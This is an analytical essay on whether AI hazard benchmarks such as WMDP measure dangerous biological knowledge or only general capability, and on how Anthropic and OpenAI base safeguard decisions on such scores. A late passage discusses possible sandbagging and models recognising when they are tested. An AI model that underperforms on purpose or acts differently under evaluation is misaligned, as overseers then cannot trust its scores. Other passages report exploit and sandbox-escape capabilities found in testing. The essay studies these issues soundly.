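The simplest latent factor model supposes that a single hidden ability lies behind all the scores:

*x*ᵢⱼ = *λ*ⱼ*θ*ᵢ + *ε*ᵢⱼ

The score of language model *i* on test *j* is *x*ᵢⱼ, rescaled so that the scores on each test have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The model's general ability, *θ*ᵢ, is unobservable and is scaled in the same way. The loading *λ*ⱼ is how strongly test *j* depends on that ability. The term *ε*ᵢⱼ covers everything else that affects the score, including special knowledge, question format and luck. If these other influences are unrelated to general ability and to one another, the correlation between tests *j* and *k* is *λ*ⱼ*λ*ₖ, because general ability is all the two tests share.

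Suppose testers give many models a quiz about organs, a test on diagnosing faults in organs, and exams in mathematics and history. They find these correlations (the numbers are invented).

| | Organ quiz | Organ faults | Mathematics | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organ quiz | 1 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Organ faults | 0.80 | 1 | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.81 | 0.72 | 1 | 0.72 |
| History | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 1 |

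The two organ tests have a correlation of 0.80, which is good convergent evidence. But the organ quiz correlates slightly more strongly with mathematics than with the other organ test, so the discriminant evidence is poor.

The factor model shows how much of the 0.80 correlation between the two organ tests general ability can explain. The quiz's loading follows from its correlations with mathematics and history and their correlation with each other: √(0.81 × 0.72 / 0.72) = 0.9. The same calculation for the fault test gives √(0.72 × 0.64 / 0.72) = 0.8. General ability alone would therefore produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 between the organ tests. That leaves only 0.08 to be explained by knowledge of organs or anything else the two tests share, such as a common author.

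Testers need many models to detect a remainder of that size. With 20 models, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.80 runs from about 0.55 to 0.92, so they could not tell 0.80 from 0.72.

### WMDP beside ordinary examinations

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made this kind of comparison for WMDP in *Safetywashing*. They tested whether benchmarks that developers present as measures of safety merely track capability, which would let a developer advertise a stronger model as a safer one. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 general benchmarks and used principal component analysis to find the weighted total on which the models differed most. This total served as each model's capabilities score and captured 70.8% of the variance. For 27 base models, which developers have not yet trained to hold conversations, it captured 78.3%. They then correlated the capabilities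 score with each safety benchmark using Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order of the models.

Ren and colleagues reversed WMDP's scale so that a higher score meant a safer model, which makes their published correlations for it negative. The table uses the original scale, so these correlations appear as positive.

| Test | Correlation with capabilities score, chat models | Base models |
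|---|---|---|
| WMDP biology | 0.875 | 0.925 |
| WMDP chemistry | 0.811 | 0.908 |
| WMDP computer security | 0.860 | 0.884 |
| MMLU | 0.832 | 0.931 |
| MedQA (medical examination questions) | 0.897 | 0.947 |
| GPQA | 0.777 | 0.804 |

MMLU and MedQA are among the 12 benchmarks that make up the capabilities score, so each correlates partly with itself. WMDP is not among them, yet it correlates with the score about as strongly. Among chat models, the correlation for WMDP as a whole is 0.886. For comparison, Ren and colleagues cite a correlation of 0.815 between the mathematics scores of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests that measure much the same thing. Squaring the WMDP figure, as Cronbach and Meehl did with correlations, gives a shared variation of 78%. At most about a fifth of the variation in how the models rank on WMDP is therefore unrelated to general ability, and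 that fifth includes measurement error.

Ren and colleagues take the result to mean that more capable models are more likely to have knowledge that someone could misuse. They also conclude that developers cannot easily use WMDP for false advertising, since a more capable model looks worse on it. Both conclusions are reasonable. But Ren and colleagues dismiss GPQA as a safety benchmark because its correlation with general capability, 0.777, makes it redundant. They also warn against the jangle fallacy, the belief that two things must differ because they have different names. By that standard, the name "Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy" is not evidence that the test measures something other than general capability.

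Correlations across ordinary models cannot show whether a hazard benchmark measures more than general ability, because developers train on similar collections of text, and a model that has learned more biology has usually learned more of everything. Stronger evidence comes from an experiment in which Li and colleagues' unlearning method sharply lowered a model's WMDP biology score but hardly changed its MMLU score. The WMDP score therefore clearly depended on something besides general ability. But the method also lowered scores on ordinary virology questions, so even this experiment, the best discriminant evidence for WMDP, does not show that the benchmark measures more than ordinary biology knowledge.

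Correlations also don't show how high the scores are. If every model scored 20 points higher on WMDP, none of the figures in the table would change. A hazard test could rank models exactly as MMLU does and still be the only way to find out when models reach a given level of hazardous knowledge. A developer who compares a score with a fixed threshold needs to know that level more than the ranking.

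Tests of practical skill may overlap less with general ability. Ren and colleagues report that scores on the software-exploitation part of CyberSecEval 2 have a correlation with general ability of only 0.50 in absolute value among chat models and 0.38 among base models. But a low correlation is not necessarily good discriminant evidence, because scores that are mostly luck correlate weakly with everything, as do scores on a test so hard that nearly every model fails.

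### Size and release date

More recent statistical studies of benchmarks have used other kinds of tests, so their findings apply to hazardous capabilities only by analogy. They are useful mainly for understanding the general factor, which may reflect something simpler than broad intelligence.

Model size, the number of adjustable values in a model, is one possible reason that scores on different benchmarks agree. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 sets of puzzles, such as recognising sarcasm or naming the shape that a piece of drawing code produces. The average rank correlation between two sets was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the score predicted by each model's size, so size explains some of the agreement but leaves much of it unexplained.

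Kearns then combined two approaches that researchers had kept separate. Computer scientists predict scores from a model's size but tend to treat the scores as free of error. Psychologists allow for error in every test but have no equivalent of model size for people. In Kearns's structured capabilities model, size influences several hidden abilities, which in turn influence the scores. The approach includes a separate error for each set of puzzles and assumes that scores rise along an S-shaped curve.

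An ordinary factor analysis of the same scores found one dominant factor with 72% of the shared variance. The structured model found three substantial factors, with 41%, 36% and 14%. Kearns concludes that the dominant factor was an illusion produced by size. However, a version of the model with the S-shaped curve but without size split the variance almost identically, into 41%, 37% and 14%, which weakens the evidence for this conclusion. The curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. The number of abilities a study finds can thus depend on the shape it assumes for the relation between ability and score.

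Kearns also tested how well the models predicted the top fifth of scores on a set of puzzles left out of the analysis. The structured model had an average error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for a rival method based on principal components. It did better on 12 of the 19 sets, but the difference in average error was far from statistically significant (*P* = 0.64), and a single set accounts for about 70% of it.

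*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) uses release date in place of model size, which leading developers seldom publish. The data come from a public leaderboard with 12 benchmarks, four of them meant to represent paid professional work. Each entry is a model at a particular setting, so one model can appear more than once. Of the 421 entries, 96 had scores on all 12 benchmarks. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and release date explained about half of the variance in entries' scores on that factor (*R*² = 0.505).

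When Zhu removed the effect of release date from every score, the first factor's share fell to 59.6%. The confidence interval for this fall runs from −5 to 33 percentage points, so the share may not have fallen. The adjustment also removes real progress, since newer models are better partly because developers have learned to build better ones. The adjusted scores show how models of about the same age differ, which would help a buyer choose between them, but a government asking whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's needs the differences over time that the adjustment removes.

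### When two tests of distinctness disagree

A benchmark can be distinct from general ability in more than one sense. Zhu's structural test checks whether the four economic benchmarks form a factor of their own. It compares the variance each factor explains with the variance expected from random numbers in a table of the same size. After the adjustment for date, the second factor had a value of 0.91, below the required 1.57. By this rule, which Zhu fixed in advance, the benchmarks share one factor and there is no separate economic ability.

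In the predictive test, Zhu leaves out one benchmark at a time and predicts its scores from the other eleven, first using their simple average and then using three factors. For the economic benchmarks, the average explained 77% of the variance and the three factors explained 81%. The improvement is small, but its confidence interval excludes zero. This result counts in favour of something beyond a single index, although Zhu's other test counts against a distinct structure.

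The two results are compatible. With 96 entries, a factor must be fairly large to stand out from random numbers, whereas a small amount of extra information can improve a prediction. But the predictive result doesn't show that the economic benchmarks measure something the others don't. The three factors also improved predictions for the other eight benchmarks, by slightly more on average, so the collection as a whole seems to contain more than one dimension. The eleven predictors for each economic benchmark also included the other economic benchmarks. And the advantage reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, although these fitted the economic scores less well.

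Developers could try both tests on hazard benchmarks. The fairest version would predict biology hazard scores from scores on general tests, without using any other hazard tests. If some models consistently scored well above the prediction on several hazard tests, the excess would be the information those tests add. Developers would have particular reason to examine such a model, since its general scores would have understated what it knows.

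Individual answers can reveal more than total scores. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) examined how 81 models responded to 398 harmful requests from HarmBench, a benchmark that measures whether models refuse rather than what they can do. They fitted statistical models to most of the responses and used them to predict the rest. The best version with a single underlying tendency had a prediction error of 0.322 (lower is better). A version with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text had an error of 0.258. Dividing the requests into seven subjects, such as cybercrime and chemical or biological harm, gave an error of 0.255, which is only slightly lower.

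A single refusal score mixes several things, and the form of a request seems to affect it about as much as the subject does. If the same holds for hazard tests, two multiple-choice tests may agree partly because they share a format. Agreement between a multiple-choice test and a practical task would be stronger convergent evidence, because their formats differ.

### Few models, and related ones

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) show how fragile such correlations can be in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, which reports results from four agent-safety benchmarks on up to 22 models. The benchmarks test whether a model recognises unsafe behaviour, resists hidden instructions and declines harmful tasks, so they too bear on hazardous capability only by analogy. Across seven models, the correlation between recognising harmless behaviour and declining harmful tasks was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off,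 but across 18 models it was +0.02. When Wang and colleagues drew groups of seven at random from the 18, a quarter had a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

Small samples can also produce false discriminant evidence. After controlling for general knowledge, measured by MMLU and GPQA, Wang and colleagues found no significant correlation between three of the safety benchmarks and success at ordinary customer-service tasks. This does not show that the benchmarks measure something other than competence, because the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more. For the test of declining harmful tasks, the interval runs from −0.79 to 0.23. Wang and colleagues do not claim discriminant validity. They do report convergent evidence, a correlation of 0.72 between the test of declining harmful tasks and a separate test of resistance to harmful requests, though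 the interval runs from 0.17 to 0.97.

The scoring rule can also affect whether a benchmark seems to measure general ability. On the benchmark for recognising unsafe behaviour, scores for the same model answers correlate with MMLU at 0.71 if the rule gives equal weight to safe and unsafe cases, but at 0.16 if it counts only the safe cases.

The number of models in a sample overstates how much independent evidence there is. Eight of Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models are different sizes of Qwen 1.5 and share most of their training. Removing one developer's models from Wang and colleagues' sample changes the correlation from +0.02 to between −0.22 and +0.39, depending on the developer. Kearns's sample of thousands has the same problem, since the leaderboard it comes from has 4,576 models but only 64 underlying designs. Kearns describes an earlier study by Ilić and Gignac that began with 3,862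 models from the same leaderboard and kept 591 after removing redundant ones. Published models are also not a random sample, because a company may release only those that did well in its own tests.

The range of models has an equally large effect. Ren and colleagues' sample runs from a tiny model to some of the best open models of early 2024, and over that range, scores on almost any two knowledge tests will correlate closely. Among today's leading models, many of which score near the maximum on WMDP, the remaining differences are small and chance accounts for more of them. WMDP's correlation with general ability would probably be lower among these models, but that wouldn't mean it had become a purer test of hazardous knowledge.

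### A network for hazardous capability

These difficulties bear on Freiesleben's proposal that benchmark makers should start from a nomological network, which he argues would suit language models better than the approaches of Messick and Kane or of Borsboom. His main example is reasoning, and he starts from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. The theory has three levels, with narrow tasks such as continuing a number sequence at the bottom, broad abilities such as reasoning in the middle, and a general factor at the top. It defines reasoning partly by its relation to memory, processing speed and the other broad abilities.

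In such a network, a high correlation with general ability does not necessarily count against a benchmark. The theory predicts that broad abilities will correlate, and the evidence is the pattern of stronger and weaker relations. WMDP's figure of 0.886 would count in its favour if the WMDP paper had predicted it, along with closer agreement with biology tests than with mathematics tests of similar quality. The paper could also have predicted that scores would fall when developers removed relevant texts from the training data, and that people would get more practical help from models with higher scores. Recording such predictions beforehand would make it much harder to explain away whatever correlation was found.

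It is doubtful that a theory of human abilities makes the right predictions about language models. Kearns reports that Ilić and Gignac tried to sort benchmarks by the abilities in the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory but could not get an acceptable fit. They ended up with two factors, one of which influenced every benchmark. Freiesleben grants that language models may differ from people but would still begin with the human theory, partly because people will interpret a word like "reasoning" as they do when talking about each other. That is a good reason to define the word carefully, but it is not evidence that a language model's abilities are structured like a person's.

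Borsboom's deeper objection is that a term's place in a network gives it a meaning but does not guarantee that it refers to anything real, and that few psychological terms have a network precise enough to single out one thing. Freiesleben replies that psychologists have poor networks because they cannot easily give the same people dozens of tests, which testers can do with language models.

More tests may not be enough, however. In Zhu's sample, the average correlation between two benchmarks is 0.79, so quite different abilities would have almost the same place in a network of correlations. Running fifty more benchmarks on the same models would mostly add more high correlations. Experiments like unlearning and data filtering are more informative because they change one kind of knowledge and leave most others alone, which comes close to the causal evidence that Borsboom asks for. A network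 for hazardous capability would therefore need causal links as well as correlations, and Borsboom seems to have the stronger argument on this point.

Freiesleben's case against Messick and Kane is also weaker for hazard tests than for reasoning tests. He prefers the network while researchers are still working out what a capability is, but grants that Kane's kind of argument becomes more useful once attention turns to the legal and ethical consequences of scores. Developers and lawmakers are already acting on hazard-test scores, so they need both the network to work out what a score means and Kane's chain of inferences to work out what it justifies. Freiesleben also mentions the view that the approaches complement each other.

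### Agreement between tests and the real task

Even perfect agreement between hazard tests would not show that they predict the real-world capability they are meant to measure. Scores on two publishers' driving-theory tests might correlate at 0.95, although neither test involves steering. Hazard tests can likewise agree because they leave out the same parts of the task.

Correlations also do not pass reliably from one measure to the next. Suppose that tests A and B correlate *r*, and that somebody has shown that B correlates *s* with real performance. The correlation between A and real performance can then be anything from

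*rs* − √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²)) to *rs* + √((1 − *r*²)(1 − *s*²)).

If test A's correlation with another test is *r* = 0.8, and that test's correlation with the outcome is *s* = 0.5, then test A's own correlation with the outcome can be anywhere from −0.12 to 0.92. Test A could therefore be an excellent predictor or a useless one. If nobody has measured *s* for either test, as is usual for biological hazards, the agreement between them doesn't limit how badly both might predict.

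The trials of novices provide some information about real performance, but they tested only whether access to models helped, so they do not show whether a higher-scoring model helps more. Testing that would require giving one group a weaker model and another a stronger one, and preferably comparing several models of similar general ability but different hazard scores.

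## How developers turn scores into safety decisions

Nobody has measured how closely hazard scores follow real performance, but developers still have to decide which models to release and with what safeguards. On Messick's and Kane's view, developers need to validate the decision they base on a score, and the evidence they need depends on what that decision is. For example, a score may justify adding a filter even if it is too weak as evidence to show that the model is dangerous.

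### The Claude Opus 4 decision

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which it had designed for models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background obtain and use biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. Anthropic did not claim that Opus 4 could do this. It called the step precautionary and provisional, explaining that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible".

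Anthropic's *System card* (2025) describes the broad set of biology tests that provided the evidence. They included LAB-Bench, questions on hazardous knowledge, virology questions with pictures, longer virology tasks, and sessions in which experts probed the model. The test closest to the threshold was an uplift trial on acquiring a biological weapon, which compared results with the model to results with the internet alone. Like most such trials at the time, it involved no laboratory work.

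Anthropic set the threshold for "significant additional risk" in this trial at five times the internet result of 25%, or 125%. Epoch AI points out that this makes sense only if scores could exceed 100%, and the card does not give the range. If the multiplier applied to odds instead, the threshold would be an achievable 62.5%, because odds of 1 to 3 would become 5 to 3. A reader who doesn't know the scale cannot tell whether Opus 4 came close to the threshold or whether any model could have reached it.

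Anthropic also did not explain where the thresholds came from, and it kept the marking scheme private. Keeping a marking scheme for weapon plans secret is easy to defend, but publishing the range of possible scores would not help an attacker. Anthropic did acknowledge the largest gap, its uncertainty about how uplift in a test translates into real-world uplift. Its best estimates relied on a probabilistic model, and it said it had funded longer studies of tacit knowledge and laboratory skill.

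### Eight developers compared

Epoch AI examined the biological evaluations of eight developers a few weeks later. Automatically marked question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Four of the eight (xAI, Mistral, Alibaba and DeepSeek) had published no evidence that they tested for biological risk, though xAI has since reported WMDP scores.

Developers test their models differently, which makes their safety decisions hard to compare. Anthropic reported ten biology tests for Opus 4, while OpenAI reported four for o3 and o4-mini. Epoch AI considers o4-mini about as capable as Opus 4 generally, but nobody outside the companies could say how o4-mini would have done in Anthropic's uplift trial. A developer that tests less has fewer chances to find a reason for concern, and a worrying result brings expense and delay. Epoch AI therefore suggests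 that readers might put more trust in outside testers, such as AISI and RAND. But outside testers often don't get access to a model before its release, and some have published results without naming the models they tested.

Epoch AI concluded that the existing evaluations were not strong evidence that language models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that Anthropic was largely justified in activating the protections. These conclusions are consistent because failing to rule out a capability can justify protections without strong evidence that the capability exists.

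### From a score to a safeguard

For Opus 4, Kane's chain of inferences from score to decision has four links.

| Inference | What has to be true | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| From scores to ability on similar tasks | The model would do about as well on other questions of the same kind | Small tests, refusals and weak prompting |
| From that ability to real capability | Someone with basic training who used the model could do the work | Written tests leave out the laboratory and the user |
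| From real capability to risk | People exist who want to do harm and lack only what the model supplies | Motive, materials and premises may be scarcer than advice |
| From risk to safeguard | The safeguard stops those people at a tolerable cost to everyone else | Filters also block legitimate work, and some users get round them |

The second link is the weakest. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, models that outscored most virologists on the VCT did not measurably raise the number of novices who completed the core laboratory sequence. The first link is much stronger, since developers can write more questions and run the model again. The fourth can also be tested, by attacking the safeguards and counting how often they fail.

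The third link depends more on people than on models. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in the biological and biomedical sciences each year, yet biological attacks are extremely rare. In it, Batalis says that having the skills does not necessarily mean wanting to use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, worries that AI could give the skills to people who have only the motive. Testing a model cannot show how many such people there are. Epoch AI reports another objection, that making a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory, which is expensive and hard to acquire without attracting attention. The reply is that quite a lot of people already have access to such a laboratory.

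The second link can be weaker in a rule-out argument. Someone arguing that a model is safe has to show only that practical success would require good answers, while an argument that it is dangerous depends on good answers leading to practical success. The weaker claim is more plausible, but it covers only the kind of help that the test examines. A model could fail every laboratory question about biological weapons and still be good at logistics. Jasper Götting of SecureBio told Transformer that the operational side of biological weapons is less well understood than the laboratory side, on which most evaluations concentrate.

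### Ruling out and ruling in

The difference between the two arguments is easy to see with invented numbers. Suppose testers think there is a 20% chance that a new model has a dangerous capability. Models with the capability score high on their test 95% of the time, and models without it score high 60% of the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the model has the capability after a high score is

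(0.20 × 0.95) / (0.20 × 0.95 + 0.80 × 0.60) = 0.19 / 0.67 ≈ 28%,

and after a low score it is

(0.20 × 0.05) / (0.20 × 0.05 + 0.80 × 0.40) = 0.01 / 0.33 ≈ 3%.

A high score hardly changes the testers' opinion because most harmless models also score high, but a low score, which dangerous models seldom get, changes it a great deal. The next table repeats the calculation for other kinds of test, starting from 20% each time.

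| Test | Dangerous models scoring high | Harmless models scoring high | Probability after a high score | Probability after a low score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 95% | 60% | 28% | 3% |
| Same test, saturated | 95% | 95% | 20% | 20% |
| Same test, weak elicitation | 70% | 60% | 23% | 16% |
| Much harder test | 40% | 2% | 83% | 13% |

Once harmless models also score high 95% of the time, a high score leaves the probability that a model is dangerous at 20%. Luca Righetti, who helped run the laboratory trial of novices, describes this change in an essay for METR. Companies used to rule out risks partly by showing that models did worse than experts on biology benchmarks. Models now beat the experts on most of these benchmarks, so companies can no longer tell from the benchmarks alone whether a model is dangerous.

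The third row shows what happens if testers fail to bring out what a model can do. If 30% of dangerous models score low because they refuse, misunderstand the format or hold back, a model with a low score has a 16% chance of being dangerous instead of 3%. OpenAI tries to avoid this in capability assessments by running models at maximum reasoning effort to get an upper bound on their capabilities.

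The much harder test in the last row could show that a model has a dangerous capability. Righetti wants tests hard enough that a pass would justify expensive action. But many dangerous models would also fail such a test, so a developer could not treat a fail as reassurance. For that, the developer would need an easier test, which would help only until models saturated it.

Running more tests adds less evidence than it seems to. If a model scored high on four tests like the original one, rather than on just one, the probability would rise from 28% to 61% if the results were independent. But hazard tests tend to share a format and to follow general ability, so the later high scores partly repeat the evidence from the first. The true probability would lie somewhere between the two figures.

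### Anthropic's two biological thresholds

Anthropic now judges its models against two levels of chemical and biological capability. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, a model at CB-1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to make a known weapon. A model at CB-2 could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 was at CB-1 but not CB-2.

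Anthropic sometimes judges a model's risk by comparing it with another model. When it released Claude Opus 5, it judged that the model posed no more chemical or biological risk than the earlier Mythos 5, and it applied the same ASL-3 protections as for Claude Opus 4.8. Comparison saves a lot of work, and Anthropic doesn't have to say how dangerous any model is in absolute terms. But if it misjudged the first model, the error carries over to every later model it compares with that one.

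The evidence on CB-2 now includes much more than question sets. Anthropic's newest card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reports that teams that included experts spent up to 16 hours on open-ended research problems with Mythos 5.2. Graders marked the teams' reports and estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in the time without the model, as did 14 of 16 in another. However, no report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model misjudges which ideas are new and which details matter.

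This exercise comes closer to the construct than a quiz, because real specialists work with the model on a problem that has no answer key. Its measure of uplift is weaker, because the 15 days and the participants' answers are both estimates of what would have happened without the model, which people estimate badly. Before the novice trial, the forecasters predicted a completion rate for the internet group that was almost twice the actual one. A control group of specialists without the model would give a more reliable figure, but it would double the number of specialists Anthropic has to find.

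Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 does not reach CB-2, but asks what higher number would have. He describes the process as gathering a lot of data and then deciding by feel, and thinks this usually gives good decisions. He doubts it would catch a sudden change in advance, since each model is only a modest improvement on the last. *Section 2*, an outside summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview card, explains that the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less emphasis on rule-in and rule-out thresholds and more on overall assessments of risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) also lists an update to the novel-weapons threshold itself.

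Relying on overall judgement is reasonable, since no single score could establish whether a model replaces a rare expert. But outsiders cannot check a judgement without a stated standard, and a developer under commercial pressure can always decide that the latest increase is too small to matter. Anthropic could keep the flexibility and still answer Mowshowitz's objection by writing down, before testing each model, which results would change its judgement.

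### OpenAI's High and Critical levels

OpenAI's policy has a High level and a Critical level above it. In biology, OpenAI said it was "treating" the GPT-5.6 models as High, wording as cautious as Anthropic's for Opus 4. This commits OpenAI to the safeguards without claiming that the models have the capability. A company can also withdraw such a rating. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI internally flagged GPT-5 as high-risk in summer 2025, then lowered the rating that autumn, although employees kept finding problematic answers.

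OpenAI publishes some indicative thresholds. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026) describes how OpenAI used them for GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biologists that it released to approved organisations in October. On a test of hazardous-biology knowledge, the threshold for High is 80%. The model scored 78.3%, or 85.0% when OpenAI counted refusals as correct. With that adjustment, it passed the High threshold on three of four tests, and OpenAI kept the High rating.

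GPT-Rosalind-6 has the same weights as GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI gave it no further training. Yet Astra scored 63.3% on this test before any adjustment, 15 points lower than GPT-Rosalind-6. Astra refused 29.2% of the questions, while GPT-Rosalind-6 refused 9.4%. The gap in scores is very weak evidence about knowledge, because it is mostly what Messick calls irrelevant difficulty, created here by the safeguards.

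Evaluators also disagree about how to adjust scores for refusals. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, gets 20 wrong and refuses 20. Its raw score is 60%. Leaving out the refusals, as SecureBio does, gives 60/80 = 75%, and counting them as correct, as OpenAI does, gives 80%. If the threshold is 80%, the model reaches it only under OpenAI's method. That method is safer for ruling out a capability.

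OpenAI went beyond precaution in cybersecurity when it placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level in September 2026. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new Astra model can code better* explains that a model at this level, given suitable tools and access, can discover new flaws and turn them into working attacks "across well-protected systems" without human direction. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, against 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and had found and used two previously unknown flaws during testing. In work led by experts, it attacked a hardened browser and ran its own code outside the browser's sandbox.

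The discoveries are better evidence than the perfect score because a previously unknown, working attack is an instance of the capability itself. Many models may soon reach 100% on a fixed set of known flaws. OpenAI can therefore conclude that the model has the capability, at least for some targets, which no developer can do for biological weapons by asking questions. A few successes are still not enough to show that the model has the capability "across well-protected systems".

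### The biology tests in the GPT-6.2 card

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the tests used to assess High biological capability from those used to assess Critical capability and those that are only informational. This is an improvement in Kane's terms because it ties a test to the conclusion it is meant to support. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes several tests that were new to him.

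Bio-Probe, which OpenAI calls exploratory, tests whether a model can predict the results of experiments. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics who had done the experiments in 2025 or 2026. The model reads the background and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the experiment supports it. Contamination is hardly a concern because the results were unpublished, and the task draws on part of what a rare expert contributes, which is judging which experiments are worth doing. However, the sample is small. If each result counted as one right or wrong answer, a model that got 14 of the 21 right would have a 95% confidence interval from about 43% to 85%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing.

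In EUREKA-Bench, another exploratory test, a model has to invent methods for prediction problems in computational biology, such as predicting how stable a protein is. OpenAI measures how well the method works on held-out data and grades its novelty separately. The reasoning is that scientific creativity could lead to dangerous research that nobody can anticipate. This is a long extrapolation, because a model may be inventive with prediction software, where a program can score every attempt, but much less inventive in research on organisms.

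The third test covers more of what written questions leave out. Sequitur Research, an outside evaluator, gave the model a simulated laboratory and several weeks' worth of work on three harmless organisms. The model had to design the experiment, operate the instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data without further guidance. The simulation assumed an advanced, well-equipped facility, so the result is evidence of what a model could do there but little evidence about a novice in a rented room. The test has no indicative threshold for concern yet. Learning how a test works in practice before basing a decision on it is sensible, but anyone who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can put it just above the current model's score.

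OpenAI kept GPT-6.2 Astra at High for biology, and its evaluators disagreed about how far the model had advanced. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz reports that scores on the High-level tests fell slightly, while Sequitur found large improvements. Two experts in pandemic science tried to elicit dangerous new ideas from a version without safeguards and found it weak at combining known concepts into new threats. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that the model scored about 61% on both the VCT and a revised version with fewer shortcuts, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra, but did worse than before on two other biology tests.

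Mowshowitz thinks the best explanation is sandbagging, performing below one's ability on a test, whether or not by choice. OpenAI did find that the model showed more signs of recognising evaluations than its predecessor. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) similarly reports that, of recent Claude models, Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 most often voiced suspicion that it was being tested. Any low score is less reassuring if the model can tell a test from real use, as in the weak-elicitation row of the table.

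For GPT-6.2 Astra, though, differences between the tests explain the scores at least as well as sandbagging does. A model that held back on hazardous biology would presumably also hold back on the VCT, but GPT-6.2 Astra's score there rose. The tests cover different skills, several are small, and Sequitur's most rewards long independent work, the skill at which newer models have improved most. Scores alone still cannot rule out sandbagging.

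SecureBio's most useful finding was about the model's safeguards rather than its capability. With its outer filters switched off, an early version refused only 2.1% of requests in a test of hazardous assistance, where earlier models had refused every request. SecureBio told OpenAI, which supplied a version that refused them all. Deciding what to do required very little inference because the test directly measured the safeguard that needed repair.

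### What better evidence would cost

SecureBio received the model on 26 October and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. In the laboratory trial of novices, the sessions alone took eight weeks, and four leading models came out in the time Righetti and his colleagues needed to run the trial. In his essay for METR, he concludes that developers cannot run such a trial for every release. He proposes separate trials about twice a year to show how far to trust the benchmarks that developers run in between.

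Cost is less of an obstacle than one might expect. Righetti puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, against an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. A benchmark can be rerun on every new model, but it loses much of its value if models beat the experts within months. Righetti considers skilled staff scarcer than money, since four people worked on the trial for over a year.

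The $1.9 million trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds of success. At the completion rate that Hong and colleagues observed, a trial would need about 800 people, 400 in each group, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. At the same cost per person, it would cost roughly $10 million. The real figure would be lower, because much of the cost is fixed and easier tasks that more people finish would reduce the number of participants needed. Even so, a trial that could provide reassurance about moderate uplift would cost several times as much as the existing one.

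Götting defends benchmarks in SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy*. He ranks types of evidence from weakest to strongest: theoretical arguments, evaluations, real-world uplift studies, and then actual attacks and near misses. Even an attack might not be conclusive, because the first offenders will probably be people who were almost able to act without AI. He concedes that the link between scores and potential harm is poorly understood, and that a company could suppress a model's performance on a hazard test while the model's underlying ability grew. But he considers evaluations the best evidence that is cheap and repeatable. He thinks critics who dismiss them demand better evidence than the pace of releases allows.

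Those critics want to see success in a real laboratory. Epoch AI quotes one of them, Norwood, who calls the move to the physical world "a significant pinch point" and argues that repeated testing there is unavoidable. The novice trial's results strengthen this position, because the benchmarks had led many experts to expect more. Righetti warns, however, that a trial can underestimate what people will eventually do with a model, because participants may be slow to learn how to use it and other companies may need months to build tools that make it more useful. A trial's results also apply only to the question it was designed to test, so the novice trial provides little direct evidence about experts trying to design something new.

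Götting proposes joining the two kinds of evidence by looking for "correlates of uplift". The name comes from vaccine research, where doctors measure antibodies instead of waiting to see who falls ill. Researchers would record where a model helped or misled people in a trial, find or write benchmark questions on the same points, and check whether differences between models in the trial match differences on the benchmark. If they do, later models could be tested with the benchmark alone. The reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues is a start, since it traced failures in the DNA task to bad advice and checked whether newer models still give it.

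This kind of calibration needs more trials than anyone has run. Suppose one trial finds that a model scoring 40% on a benchmark raises novices' success rate by 5 percentage points, and a second finds that a model scoring 60% raises it by 15. Extending a straight line through these results gives 25 points for a model that scores 80%. If each trial has a margin of error of 10 points, the margin on the prediction is √(2² + 1²) × 10 ≈ 22 points, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 47. The relation may also not be linear. Götting himself expects sudden jumps in usefulness once a capability passes some level, as happened with coding agents. And if developers train models with the calibrated benchmark in mind, the relation between score and uplift may no longer hold.

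### Acting before proof

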